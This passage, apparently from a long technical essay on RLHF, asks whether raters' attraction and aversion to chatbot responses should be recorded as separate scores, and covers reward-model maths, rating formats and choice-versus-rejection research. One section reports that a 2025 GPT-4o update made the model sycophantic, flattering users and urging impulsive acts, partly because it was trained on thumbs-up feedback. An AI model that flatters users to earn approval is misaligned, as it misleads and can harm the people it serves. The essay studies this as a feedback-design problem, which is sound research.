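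If this is right, attraction and aversion could both exist and still contribute to one score. However, the theory is partly true by definition. Byrnes writes that it "should feel almost tautological" that people do things exactly when the valence is positive, so examples of people acting on mixed motives can't be evidence against that claim.

The theory also gives less support to scalar reward models than it seems to, because it assigns a single number to a thought rather than to the thing the thought is about. Byrnes's example is having mixed feelings about the gym. "I will keep my New Year's resolution" has positive valence, "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" has negative valence, and going to the gym itself has no well-defined valence. A frank scan report could likewise prompt both "at last I'll know" and "it might be cancer". A reward model has to give the report one score, regardless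 of which thought the rater has when choosing.

In *On Valence*, the philosopher Carruthers (2023) offers a compromise. Carruthers reports growing agreement that valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions, but thinks "common scale" may be the better term. People can compare positive and negative valence and trade one against the other, but the brain processes them in largely distinct networks, so they don't form a single line with a midpoint. Positive valence mainly involves the ventral striatum and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, and negative valence the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. Nearby regions then combine valence with the likelihood of each outcome and the effort it requires.

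This is close to the formula u = a − w v, in that two quantities are combined just before a choice. But it is indirect evidence about approach and avoidance, because Carruthers distinguishes valence from urges to act. The sight of a bear causes both the urge to run and the badness of the fear, and on this account neither causes the other.

Two brain systems might encode a single number. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering points out that computers can store a minus sign but neurons can't fire at a negative rate. A brain with only one system for pleasure and pain would need a high resting rate so that it could signal pain by slowing down. With one system for good events and another for bad ones, both could stay nearly silent most of the time, which would save energy. The essay is openly speculative, but it shows that separate circuits alone don't establish separate scores. If only one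 system is active at a time, their activity contains no more information than one signed number.

### What comparisons cannot recover

Even if raters have separate attraction and aversion scores, ordinary comparisons would leave two things undetermined, no matter how many comparisons a developer collected.

One is the zero point. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let f(x) be any amount that depends only on the prompt. Replace r with r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). For any two responses A and B to the same prompt,

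r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + f(x) − r(x, B) − f(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Every predicted choice therefore stays the same. Conversely, because σ is strictly increasing, two sets of scores that predict the same choices must have the same differences between responses, so they can differ only by a constant for each prompt.

A developer could give any response A a score of zero by setting f(x) = −r(x, A), so a negative score doesn't mean that a response is bad. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable either, because f can be different for each prompt. If a recipe scores 3 and a prognosis scores 1, the developer can't conclude that raters liked the recipe more.

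The other thing that comparisons leave undetermined is how the net value divides into attraction and aversion. Keep w fixed and above zero, add any amount c to a response's attraction, and add c/w to its aversion. The new net value is

u′ = (a + c) − w(v + c/w) = a + c − w v − c = a − w v = u.

All choices stay the same, and c can differ between responses as long as neither score falls below zero. In the running example, where w = 1, adding c = −7 to A's scores of 8 and 7 gives 1 and 0, the same scores as B, the polite deferral. Comparisons at one fixed weight therefore cannot show whether a rater has strong mixed feelings about a response or is indifferent to it.

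A neural network with two outputs will still produce two numbers when trained on such comparisons. But the split between them will depend on the network's starting parameters and other details of training, because the data don't determine it.

Comparisons at two known weights would settle part of this. If A's lead over B in net value is 2.1 at w = 0.7 and −2.1 at w = 1.3, then A's aversion exceeds B's by (2.1 + 2.1) / (1.3 − 0.7) = 7, and its attraction exceeds B's by 2.1 + 0.7 × 7 = 7. These are only differences between responses, so the zero points of both scores remain unknown. A developer also rarely knows anyone's weight in advance.

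### Raters who weigh aversion differently

The leads of 2.1 and −2.1 come from the running example. A rater with w = 0.7, who is fairly untroubled by bad news, gives A a net value of 8 − 0.7 × 7 = 3.1. A rater with w = 1.3, who is more troubled by it, gives A −1.1. B has no aversion, so its net value is 1 for every rater. The table also includes the gentler version of A, with the same attraction but an aversion of 3.

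| Weight (w) | Net value of A | Net value of gentler A | Net value of B | Chance of choosing A over B | Chance of choosing gentler A over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 1 | 89% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 1.3 | −1.1 | 4.1 | 1 | 11% | 96% |

In an even mix of raters with weights of 0.7 and 1.3, A wins half its comparisons with B, so a scalar reward model gives them the same score, even though most of these raters have a clear preference. The scalar model's average loss is about 0.69 per comparison, whereas a model given each rater's weight could reach about 0.34. A chatbot with access to the weights could also give A to the first group and B to the second, and each user would then prefer the response they got 89% of the time.

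That doesn't yet require a second score. If one user writes "just tell me straight" and another writes "I'm very nervous", those words are part of the prompt, and a scalar reward model can learn to score A highly after the first and poorly after the second. With two scores, a developer who knew a and v could predict choices at a weight that no rater in the data had, while a scalar model would need new examples. At w = 2, for instance, A's net value is −6 and people would almost never choose it over B.

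A single score can also predict a majority's choices when raters differ only in w, the weight they give to aversion. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Lambert's lecture cites as a limit on combining people's preferences, rules out a fair general method for turning individual rankings into a collective one, but this case is easier. A's lead over B is the difference in attraction minus w times the difference in aversion, so it changes sign at most once as w rises. If raters chose without noise, everyone who preferred A would therefore be on one side of some weight, and the majority would always agree with the rater whose weight is the median. That rater's net value would predict every majority vote, but it would be a poor guide to serving everyone else.

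Scalar scores fail more seriously when the weight changes between comparisons, for example because a rater grows more anxious during a session. Suppose there is a third option, C, a partial explanation with an attraction of 5 and an aversion of 4. At w = 0.7, the rater picks A over B 89% of the time. Later, at w = 1.3, the rater picks B over C 77% of the time, because C's net value has fallen to −0.2, and C over A 71% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two percentages would predict that A beats C 96% of the time, but at w = 1.3 it does so only 29% of the time.

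A second score would not fix the cycle on its own, because the model would also need to receive or infer the weight in each comparison. Adding context to the prompt would not help either if nobody recorded what had changed.

### Refusals and hard limits

Some raters won't choose between two responses, and if they consider neither at least as good as the other, they violate completeness. Some interfaces hide these cases by requiring a choice. According to Lambert, raters in the early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale with no tie, so every answer had to favor one response.

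Suppose a rater skips any comparison in which a response has an aversion above 6. The rater always skips a pair of responses with A's scores, but never skips a pair with B's scores and picks one at random. At w = 1, all four responses have a net value of 1, so no rule based only on that score can predict which pair the rater will skip. Predicting the skips requires a second output, though this might just be a probability of skipping. If the developer discards skipped comparisons, the most aversive responses disappear from the data.

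Hard limits conflict with continuity. If a patient rejects any gamble with even a tiny chance of a response whose aversion is above 6, such as A, no probability of the gentle explanation below 100% can compensate for the remaining chance of A. The utility of A would have to be infinitely low, so the construction with gambles fails.

A hard limit causes trouble for a developer mainly when the raters did not apply it. A cutoff on net value that blocks A at w = 1 also blocks B, because both score 1. A more graphic account of the illness, with an attraction of 20 and an aversion of 9, has a net value of 11 and would easily pass. Raising w makes the cutoff stricter, but for any fixed weight, a response with enough attraction still passes. If the raters did apply the limit, a scalar model could learn from their comparisons to give a very low score to everything beyond it.

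### An exchange about positive and negative motivation

The missing zero point is also part of a debate about whether positive and negative motivation differ at all. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote in his Alignment Forum notes, *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, that the distinction means little for goals expressed as reward or utility functions, because it depends on how the functions are normalised. For example, rewards of −1 and 0 lead to the same choice as rewards of 9 and 10.

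Ngo thought the distinction between seeking and avoiding became sharp for goals expressed as world-models, as in predictive processing, a theory in which the brain acts to make its own predictions come true. Such a goal represents something that the agent moves either toward or away from. A commenter illustrated this with beacons in an open field. One attractive beacon can bring a person to an exact spot, but steering them there with repellent beacons takes a great many, and they may avoid the whole area instead. This difference is real, but a single score for each point in the field can capture it, with a peak at an attractive beacon or a pit at each repellent one.

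Ngo's remark about normalisation depends on the agent's lifespan being fixed. In that case, adding a constant to every reward leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged, according to a 2014 result by Brian Tomasik cited in the Reducing Suffering essay. If the agent can choose when to stop, the constant can change which behaviour is best. For example, two steps at −1 each total −2, which is better than five steps at −0.5 each, which total −2.5. Adding 1 to every step changes the totals to 0 and 2.5, so the longer path becomes better. The constant is harmless in the usual RLHF set-up because each response gets one reward.

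The essay also quotes Len Schubert on a robot that learns only from pleasure. If the robot enjoyed caring for an injured leg, it would try to get injured. If its designers instead shifted its whole scale of feelings upward until none was negative, and its behaviour stayed the same, it would still cry for help when hurt. Schubert doubted that this shift would remove the pain.

Byrnes replied to Ngo with an argument based on run-and-tumble motion, which the valence series also describes. A bacterium keeps swimming in the same direction while things go well and picks a new direction at random when they go badly. Byrnes suspects that human valence descends from a similar signal in worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago. Byrnes calls positive and negative valence "deeply different" because an appealing idea makes a person act, while an unappealing one makes the person think of something else.

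The difference between approach and avoidance comes from a threshold. Byrnes describes the brain as comparing the value of the current plan with the estimated value of a random new one. A plan worth 5 is worth keeping if the average alternative is worth 3, and remains so if both values rise by 10. This comparison provides a meaningful zero point, so one signal is enough.

Another commenter agreed with Ngo's first point and offered a different explanation for why the two kinds of motivation feel distinct: shifting all rewards doesn't change what an agent eventually learns, but it can make learning much slower. The proof uses REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method. The agent samples an output, receives a reward R and changes its parameters in proportion to R × s, where s is the gradient of the log-probability of that output. The average of s is always zero, because the probabilities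 of all outputs must sum to one. Adding k to every reward therefore adds k × 0 to the average update. For a single parameter, the variance of the update changes by

2k E[R s²] + k² E[s²],

where E denotes an average over the agent's outputs. The commenter assumed that k is positive and the average reward is zero, and wrote that both terms are obviously non-negative. The second is, but the first need not be. If the outputs with low rewards also have large values of s², then E[R s²] is negative.

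For example, suppose an agent chooses X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time, and its one parameter is the log-odds of X. Then s is 0.2 for X and −0.8 for Y. Rewards of 1 for X and −4 for Y average zero. The updates, which are the rewards multiplied by s, are 0.2 and 3.2, with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.44. Adding 3 to both rewards makes them 4 and −1, so both updates become 0.8 and the variance falls to zero.

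Moving the average reward away from zero has removed all the noise. The commenter's broader conclusion still holds for large shifts, because the k² term eventually dominates. For example, adding 100 raises the variance to about 1,505. So a badly placed zero slows learning, but the best place for it depends on the agent's current behaviour as well as its rewards, and is not always the average reward.

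The commenter speculated that evolution gave humans a fixed baseline suited to ancestral conditions, and that mild depression or mania might be a baseline that is slightly off. Someone, almost certainly Ngo, replied that such results are nearly irrelevant to agents with realistic limits on computation. The example in the reply was AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, which Ngo also criticised in signed comments elsewhere in the Shortform. According to the reply, an agent that directly experiences only a tiny part of a very large world has to generalise from that part, and shifting the average reward "might totally break your learning".

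The two-output example supports this objection. With the original rewards, an agent that has tried only Y gets an update of 3.2, which makes X more likely. With 100 added, the same experience gives an update of −76.8, which makes Y more likely. The two versions give the same update on average, but an agent that meets each situation only once never gets that average, and its first updates may affect how it behaves in situations it hasn't seen. The commenter partly accepted this and suggested that the invariance might be true but not useful in practice.

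### Jeffrey's zero

Another reply was that one well-known utility theory does have a natural zero. In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey assigned desirability to propositions by how good it would be to learn they are true. If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. Jeffrey gave any tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", a desirability of zero because learning it is no news.

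Since "X or not X" is a tautology, P(X) D(X) + P(not X) D(not X) = 0, where P is probability and D is desirability. Therefore

D(not X) = −[P(X) / P(not X)] × D(X).

If X is good news, then not-X must be bad news. If a lottery ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a prize with a desirability of 999, losing has a desirability of only −1, because the holder already expected to lose. The commenter concluded that, in this theory, it makes sense to call one thing twice as good as another.

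*A note on the scaling of desirability*, by Schwarz, explains that the zero moves whenever beliefs change. Take two equally likely possibilities worth +1 and −1. Before the agent learns anything, the tautology is worth their average, which is zero. When the agent learns that the bad possibility is the actual one, that news is still worth −1 if the underlying values stay fixed, but it is worth 0 if the tautology stays at zero, because the agent already knows it. Schwarz, following a later paper by Jeffrey, regards this as a choice of scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, and warns against drawing substantive conclusions from it.

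For a reward model, Jeffrey's zero would correspond to what the rater expected to read. B might be good news to someone used to bad chatbots and bad news a year later, once they were used to better ones, even if their ranking of responses never changed. Using this zero would let a developer distinguish pleasant surprises from disappointments, but not A from B, since both would still have the same net value.

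### A test for the designer

Before building a model to predict a second score, a developer can check whether that score would change any decisions. When the decision is only how to rank responses, the check compares them in pairs. If one response is both more attractive and more aversive than another, their net values are equal when w, the weight on aversion, equals the difference in attraction divided by the difference in aversion. Their ranking reverses only if w crosses that value. If the more attractive response is never the more aversive one, the ranking is the same at every weight.

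The whole test has four steps:

1. List every decision that will use the scores, such as training the policy, blocking a response, sending it to a reviewer or choosing how to rewrite it.
2. Ask raters to score attraction and aversion for a small sample of real responses, and look for pairs in which one response is higher on both. For each pair, calculate the weight at which the ranking reverses and judge whether users' weights plausibly fall on both sides of it.
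3. For decisions other than ranking, find responses with similar net values but different attraction and aversion, like A and B, and ask whether the decision should treat them differently.
4. If step 2 or step 3 turns up a difference that matters, look for a cheaper remedy. Adding context to the prompt may capture changing weights. Comparing each response with giving no answer supplies a zero point, and a record of skipped comparisons may be enough to predict refusals.

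The ranking of A and B reverses at a weight of 7 / 7 = 1, in the middle of the range from 0.7 to 1.3, so a second score could change which response a user gets. The ranking of the gentler version of A and B reverses at 7 / 3, or about 2.3. If no user's weight is that high, a single score ranks that pair correctly for everyone.

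## Collecting feedback that records attraction and aversion separately

Step 2 of this test requires attraction and aversion scores, which the usual RLHF interface doesn't collect. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) write that pairwise comparison is so common that many people treat it as the definition of RLHF. They surveyed 141 papers in which people also taught machines through demonstrations, corrections and ordinary language, and they consider comparison a very limited form of feedback.

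### Six rating formats

The table lists six formats, roughly in order of the effort they take, including the effort of explaining the format as well as the clicks. The examples again use the torn rater, who reads the frank scan report (attraction 8, aversion 7), and the cold rater, who reads the polite deferral (attraction 1, aversion 0). In the two comparison formats, each rater compares the response with another of the same net value.

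| Format | Torn rater | Cold rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced comparison | near-random pick | near-random pick |
| Comparison with ties | tie | tie |
| Bipolar scale, −10 to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Thumbs up or down | up, down or no click | probably no click |
| Paired unipolar scales, each 0 to 10 | 8 and 7 | 1 and 0 |
| Evaluative space grid, each side 0 to 4 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 |

A forced comparison takes one click, but it records a near-random pick the same way as a firm preference. A tie option lets raters avoid picking at random and immediately shows the developer that two net values are close. But it doesn't distinguish raters who are torn from those who don't care.

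Raters using a bipolar scale score each response separately, which gives the developer the zero point that comparisons lack. But a rater who is both drawn to a response and put off by it still gives it the same score as a rater who is indifferent.

Users of a finished product give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, but only some bother to click. Suppose 100 people see each response. The frank report gets 40 thumbs up and 40 down, while the deferral gets two of each. Both have a net score of zero, but the number of clicks shows that people react more strongly to the frank report. It doesn't show whether all 80 people who clicked had mixed feelings, or 40 loved the report and 40 hated it.

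Paired unipolar scales are the simplest format that separates the two raters. In *The path of ambivalence*, participants thought only about the positive side of a word or picture, ignoring the negative side, and rated how positive it was. They rated the negative side in the same way. The experimenters combined the positive rating P and the negative rating N into a measure of ambivalence:

ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|.

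The frank report scores 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 and the deferral scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The formula is good for finding torn raters but poor for finding indifferent ones. Ratings of 6 and 2 give 4 − 4 = 0, and so do ratings of 0 and 0. A developer should therefore store both ratings as well as the result.

The evaluative space grid collects both ratings with one mark. Larsen and colleagues, who also ran the film and graduation surveys, published it in 2009. Its columns are five levels of positive feeling, its rows are five levels of negative feeling, and the rater marks one of the 25 squares. The grid takes longer to explain than two sliders and is coarser. If 10 on the sliders becomes 4 on the grid, the frank report's 8 and 7 both round to 3, and the small positive difference between them is lost.

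Researchers can also discard the second score after collecting it. In the brain-imaging study *Aging is associated with a prefrontal lateral-medial shift during picture-induced negative affect*, people rated pictures on the grid, and the researchers then converted the ratings to a nine-point scale from very negative to very positive to compare them with published norms. The obvious conversion is to subtract the negative score from the positive one and add 5. Five different squares then become a neutral 5, from no feelings at all to the strongest feelings of both kinds.

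### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the rollout.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weights on those signals shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

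This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI launched the update because small user trials had gone well, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

Collecting two scores might not have prevented this. A user who has just read a warm endorsement of a bad business plan might honestly report an attraction of 8 and an aversion of 1. Training on the net value of 7 would reward flattery as much as training on a thumbs-up does. The user would need a chance to answer after the plan has failed. The episode is better evidence about when developers collect feedback and how much weight they give it than about how many scales they use.

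### Satisfaction and dissatisfaction

Market researchers have argued for years about whether dissatisfaction is just the opposite of satisfaction. Souders and Yu (2025) review this work in *Beyond the bipolar* and favor measuring the two on separate scales. In their main example, a meal tastes superb but arrives 45 minutes late. The customer might be 9 out of 10 satisfied with the food and 8 out of 10 dissatisfied with the timing, but a single rating would land near the middle. Souders and Yu expect the satisfaction score to better predict whether the customer orders again, and the dissatisfaction score to better predict complaints and refund requests.

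The example is weak support for separate attraction and aversion scores, because two ordinary bipolar ratings, one for the food and one for the delivery, would also preserve the praise and the complaint. The scan report is harder to capture with a single scale per topic, because the same sentence about a possible malignancy both attracts and frightens the patient.

Souders and Yu recommend paired scales when the question is why or how people are satisfied, and whenever ambivalence or indifference is likely. As one reason, they cite a study in which some people who had picked the midpoint of a bipolar scale said they had mixed feelings. They consider a bipolar scale enough when the question is only whether people are satisfied, and when attitudes are stable and clearly positive or negative.

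The paper is a narrative review, so Souders and Yu selected studies to support an argument and did not search systematically or pool the results. They also ran their own test on survey data from 214 technology users. Satisfaction and dissatisfaction correlated at −.48, so each accounted for only 23% of the variation in the other. When Souders and Yu added the two separate scores to a combined one, they could explain 5 percentage points more of the variation in people's intention to keep using the technology.

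Souders and Yu acknowledge that a model with one underlying factor fitted the data better than a model with two. But this comparison is weak evidence for either model, because the two almost certainly covered different questionnaire items. A model's degrees of freedom are roughly the number of facts in the data minus the number of quantities the model can adjust. For the same items, a standard one-factor model has one more degree of freedom than a two-factor model, but Souders and Yu report 8 for one factor and 25 for two.

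All of this concerns satisfaction, which is a customer's judgment of something that has already happened. Satisfaction is closer to attraction and aversion than helpfulness and harmlessness are, because it is the customer's own reaction, but a dissatisfied customer does not necessarily want to get away from anything.

### Choosing and rejecting

A developer could also keep the comparison but ask some raters which of two responses they would choose and others which they would reject. If people weigh good and bad points the same way for both questions, the percentage who choose a response and the percentage who reject it should add up to 100%.

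Eldar Shafir reported in *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) that the option people choose and the option they reject are often not opposites. In one problem, people decided which of two parents should be awarded custody of a child, or which should be denied it. One parent was average in every respect. The other, "enriched" parent had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. The enriched parent received 64% of the awards and 55% of the denials. Shafir explained this by "compatibility", meaning that people look for good points when choosing and bad points when rejecting. In the terms used here, the weight w on aversion is lower when people choose than when they reject.

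*Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 Americans online. For the seven problems with two options, the table gives the sum of the percentage who chose the enriched option and the percentage who rejected it.

| Problem | Shafir, 1993 | Replication, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Custody | 64 + 55 = 119 | 54.3 + 47.5 = 101.8 |
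| Holiday | 67 + 48 = 115 | 44.4 + 51.4 = 95.8 |
| University course | 75 + 35 = 110 | 54.5 + 40.6 = 95.1 |
| Lottery, first version | 75 + 50 = 125 | 81.7 + 31.3 = 113.0 |
| Lottery, second version | 77 + 40 = 117 | 85.2 + 33.4 = 118.6 |
| Ice cream | 72 + 45 = 117 | 56.4 + 46.9 = 103.3 |
| Election candidate | 21 + 92 = 113 | 9.3 + 70.9 = 80.2 |

The effect replicated only in the two lottery problems. It reversed in the election problem and in an eighth problem with three lotteries, and the other four showed no effect. Across all eight, the standardised effect size fell from 0.32 to −0.01.

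Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for a rival explanation, accentuation, which Wedell proposed in 1997. The idea is that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options count for more when they choose. Suppose the enriched option leads by one point of net value, and this lead counts fully when people choose but only half as much when they reject. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that 73% of people choose it and 38% reject it, a total of 111%. If it trails by one point instead, the figures are 27% and 62%, a total of 89%. The totals differ from 100% even though the calculation uses no separate score for aversion.

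Careless answers can also make the rates at which people choose and reject an option add up to more than 100%. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, assumes that rejecting is harder than choosing, so answers drift toward an even split. If 70% of people prefer one of two options, 70% choose it. If noise reduces its lead when people are asked which to reject, so that only 60% of answers favour it, 40% reject it and the two rates total 110%. A developer could then mistake the effect of inattention for ambivalence.

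Ganzach concludes that accentuation explains Shafir's original results as well as compatibility does. The 1993 election problem is an exception. The enriched candidate was unpopular, so accentuation predicts a total below 100%, but the actual total was 113%.

More recent data are also hard to explain by noise. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, found that people now saw the supposedly neutral parent in the custody problem as quite a good one. After testing new attributes, they gave an updated version to 552 people. The enriched parent received 71% of the awards and 57% of the denials, a total of 128%. A second version, given to 564 people, produced a total of 119%. Noise can raise the rejections of a popular option toward 50% but not beyond it. If half of the 552 people answered the denial question, 57% is about 2.3 standard errors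 above 50%.

The wording of a comparison probably changes the weight on aversion for some materials, but nobody can predict by how much without a pilot study. Developers should choose one wording and keep to it. Subtracting the "reject" answers from the "choose" answers would be a poor substitute for asking about attraction and aversion directly.

### When raters want neither response

The question also affects how often people refuse to answer. In *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject*, the usual differences between selecting and rejecting reversed when all the options were bad. Su and Shenhav measured refusals directly in *Fewer Voters Opt Out of Decisions to Reject the Worst Candidate*. They invented election candidates to match or contradict the 91 participants' political views. Some participants voted for the better candidate and others against the worse one, and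 all of them could skip any ballot.

For the least desirable quarter of candidate pairs, people voting for a candidate skipped 82.8% of ballots, while people voting against one skipped 27.6%. For the most desirable quarter, people voting for a candidate skipped 5.6%. In the published version, *Rejection-based choices discourage people from opting out of voting*, disliking both candidates is by far the strongest predictor of skipping among people voting for a candidate.

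This is a reason for developers to include an "I would use neither" button when they ask raters to choose between responses. Clicking it mostly means that both responses are bad, which ordinary comparisons can't reveal. The button would be much less informative if raters were asked which response to reject. However, the participants were voting on imaginary politicians, and skipping also let them finish sooner, as it would for paid raters.

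The button can also help estimate w. Suppose that having no answer is worth zero and that a rater answers without error. If the rater would use a response that scores 8 for attraction and 7 for aversion, then 8 − 7w is above zero, so w is below 1.14. If the rater would not use one that scores 5 and 6, then 5 − 6w is below zero, so w is above 0.83. Together, these two clicks show that w is between 0.83 and 1.14.

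### Existing data with room for two signals

Some datasets already record more than a preference. Nvidia researchers released HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024. It builds on a dataset in which raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It also records which of two responses a rater preferred, how strongly, and why, in the rater's own words.

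None of the five scores measures attraction or aversion. A rater may welcome high verbosity, for example, or find it tiresome. The written reasons are more promising. In them, a rater may name something attractive ("the second one has a clear table") or something to avoid ("the first one lectures me"). A developer could sort these remarks into attractions and aversions and count them. The counts would be rough, because people write reasons to defend a choice they have already made, and leave out whatever seemed too obvious or personal to mention.

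Scoring rubrics with negative points have the opposite strengths. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of how language models handle 5,000 health conversations, OpenAI had physicians write criteria worth from −10 to 10 points each. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. If the maximum is 20, a response with 15 points for good content and −10 for a dangerous omission scores 5/20, or 25%, the same as a response with 5 points for good content and no deductions. Keeping the two subtotals would distinguish these responses without any extra grading.

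Rubrics like this are a good model for storing two numbers, but the subtotals would still be physicians' views of quality, when the feedback should record patients' reactions.

### A form for raters

The following form collects both scores for a pair of responses. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Each rater starts with this instruction: "Imagine that you sent this message and have just read the answer. Rate your own reaction, not how good the answer would be for other people. An answer can draw you in and put you off at the same time, or do neither."
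2. Each response appears on its own page with two questions. "How strongly does this answer draw you in, so that you want to keep reading it or use it?" "How strongly does this answer put you off, so that you want to stop reading it or get away from it?" Both scales run from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely), and neither slider has a starting position.
3. Under each question is an optional box: "Which part, if any, did this?"
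4. The two responses then appear side by side: "Which would you choose?" The options are the first answer, the second answer, "no preference" and "I would use neither".
5. For a random fifth of the pairs, other raters see "Which would you reject?" instead.
6. One pair in ten comes back later in the session with the responses in the opposite order and no sign that it is a repeat.
7. The software logs the order of the questions, the time each answer took and the pair's position in the session.

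Raters give their ratings before making the comparison so that they don't adjust the ratings to justify their choice. Half of the raters should see the "draw you in" question first and half should see the other question first, because question order affected how many people reported mixed feelings in the film study by Larsen and colleagues.

Asking two questions might also make raters agree with each other more, as Safe RLHF found for helpfulness and harmlessness. Souders and Yu would give the negative scale more steps than the positive one, since people react more sharply to bad experiences. The form uses equal scales so that a person can compare the raw scores at a glance, though a model that estimates w could adjust for unequal ones.

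The log matters because a rating depends on the rater's state. In Metz and colleagues' formal description of feedback, a measurement depends on a "feedback state" that includes the rater's knowledge and exhaustion. Repeat pairs serve the same purpose as the log, because they can be used to test whether a rater is consistent.

Annotators must give four ratings and a comparison on the full form, instead of the single click needed in the standard interface. A developer could use the full form for a sample of prompts where mixed feelings seem likely, such as medical and legal questions, and collect one-click comparisons for the rest.

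### Five items and four distortions

Even a careful form can produce a pattern in the scores that isn't in the rater's feelings. The table below shows hypothetical scores from one rater for five responses, with attraction first and aversion second. The "actual" column shows what the rater feels, and the other columns show what the rater might report.

| Response | Actual | Halo | Fatigue | "How harmful?" | "How unappealing?" |
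| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank scan report | 8, 7 | 10, 5 | 8, 7 | 8, 0 | 8, 2 |
| Polite deferral | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 9 |
| Clear soup recipe | 7, 0 | 9, 0 | 7, 0 | 7, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Fever advice buried in disclaimers | 2, 6 | 0, 8 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 8 |
| Praise for a bad business plan | 8, 1 | 10, 0 | 8, 8 | 8, 6 | 8, 2 |
| Correlation | .07 | −.48 | .68 | .38 | −1 |

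The actual attraction and aversion scores are almost uncorrelated. A halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences more specific judgements. Here, when the net value is above zero, the rater adds two points to attraction and subtracts two from aversion, as far as the scale allows, and does the reverse when it is below zero. The correlation drops to −.48, which makes attraction and aversion look like partial opposites. Souders and Yu found the same correlation in their survey, but nobody knows how much of it was due to a halo effect.

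Fatigue creates the opposite error. By the last two responses, the rater has stopped reading the second question and repeats the first answer. This raises the correlation to .68 and makes the flattery, which the rater only enjoyed, look more ambivalent than the scan report. A tired rater could also click at random, which would push the correlation toward zero and make the two scores look independent.

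The last two columns show scores from poorly worded questions. When "How harmful is this answer?" replaces the question about being put off, raters give the scan report 0 and the flattery 6. The two scores look separate only because the second now measures harm instead of aversion. "How unappealing is this answer?" is worse. Raters can reasonably take it to mean "how far is it from appealing?", in which case each aversion score is 10 minus the attraction score, and the dull deferral gets the highest aversion score.

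Repeat pairs can reveal fatigue if the rater was fresh on one of the two occasions, but not the halo effect or a misread question, because the rater will make the same mistake twice. To reduce the halo effect, a developer can have one group of raters score only attraction and another score only aversion. Raters then aren't tempted to make two answers agree, although an overall impression can still influence each score.

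A pilot with a few well-chosen responses is enough to catch the worst wording problems. The disclaimers should score high on aversion even though they are harmless, and the deferral should score near zero on both scales. If raters give the deferral an aversion score of 9, they are reporting boredom and the question needs rewording.

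## Checking whether a judgement was driven by fear or by desire

Good wording can't show why a rater gave the frank scan report an aversion score of 7 and then picked the polite deferral. The rater may have dreaded the word "malignant". Another rater might give identical answers because they spent the morning screening violent posts for a different client, or because their employer docks pay for approving anything an auditor later calls harmful.

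### Fear of the response and fear from elsewhere

A judgement is fear-driven when it depends mainly on what the rater wanted to avoid, and desire-driven when it depends mainly on what the rater wanted to obtain. Fear-driven feedback is sometimes more reliable, so the common personal advice to act from excitement rather than fear is not useful for feedback data. For example, if a chatbot tells someone to clean a bathroom with bleach and ammonia together, which produces a toxic gas, a rater who recoils is a better guide than one who admires the clear instructions.

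A rater's fear is informative when it responds to a real harm in the response, but it distorts the judgement when it comes from the rater's mood, workload or penalties for mistakes, because the rater could just as easily have felt it about another response. To tell the two apart, a developer can keep the response the same, change the rater's circumstances and see whether the judgement changes.

A reward model should predict how the eventual reader will react, so a calm rater isn't always ideal. A patient waiting for scan results is probably frightened, and a calm rater may underestimate how much the scan report will hurt to read. Correcting for a rater's fear should remove only the part that the reader won't share, such as worry about docked pay.

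### How fear changes judgements of risk

Psychologists call an emotion incidental when it comes from one situation and influences a judgement about another. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks, even though both emotions are unpleasant. This happened both with people's usual levels of fear and anger and with emotions the experimenters provoked.

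*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, a national experiment with 973 Americans after the September 11th attacks, found that fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans for precautions, while anger lowered both. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* describes the usual explanation, that fear goes with a sense of uncertainty and little personal control, and anger with a sense of certainty and control.

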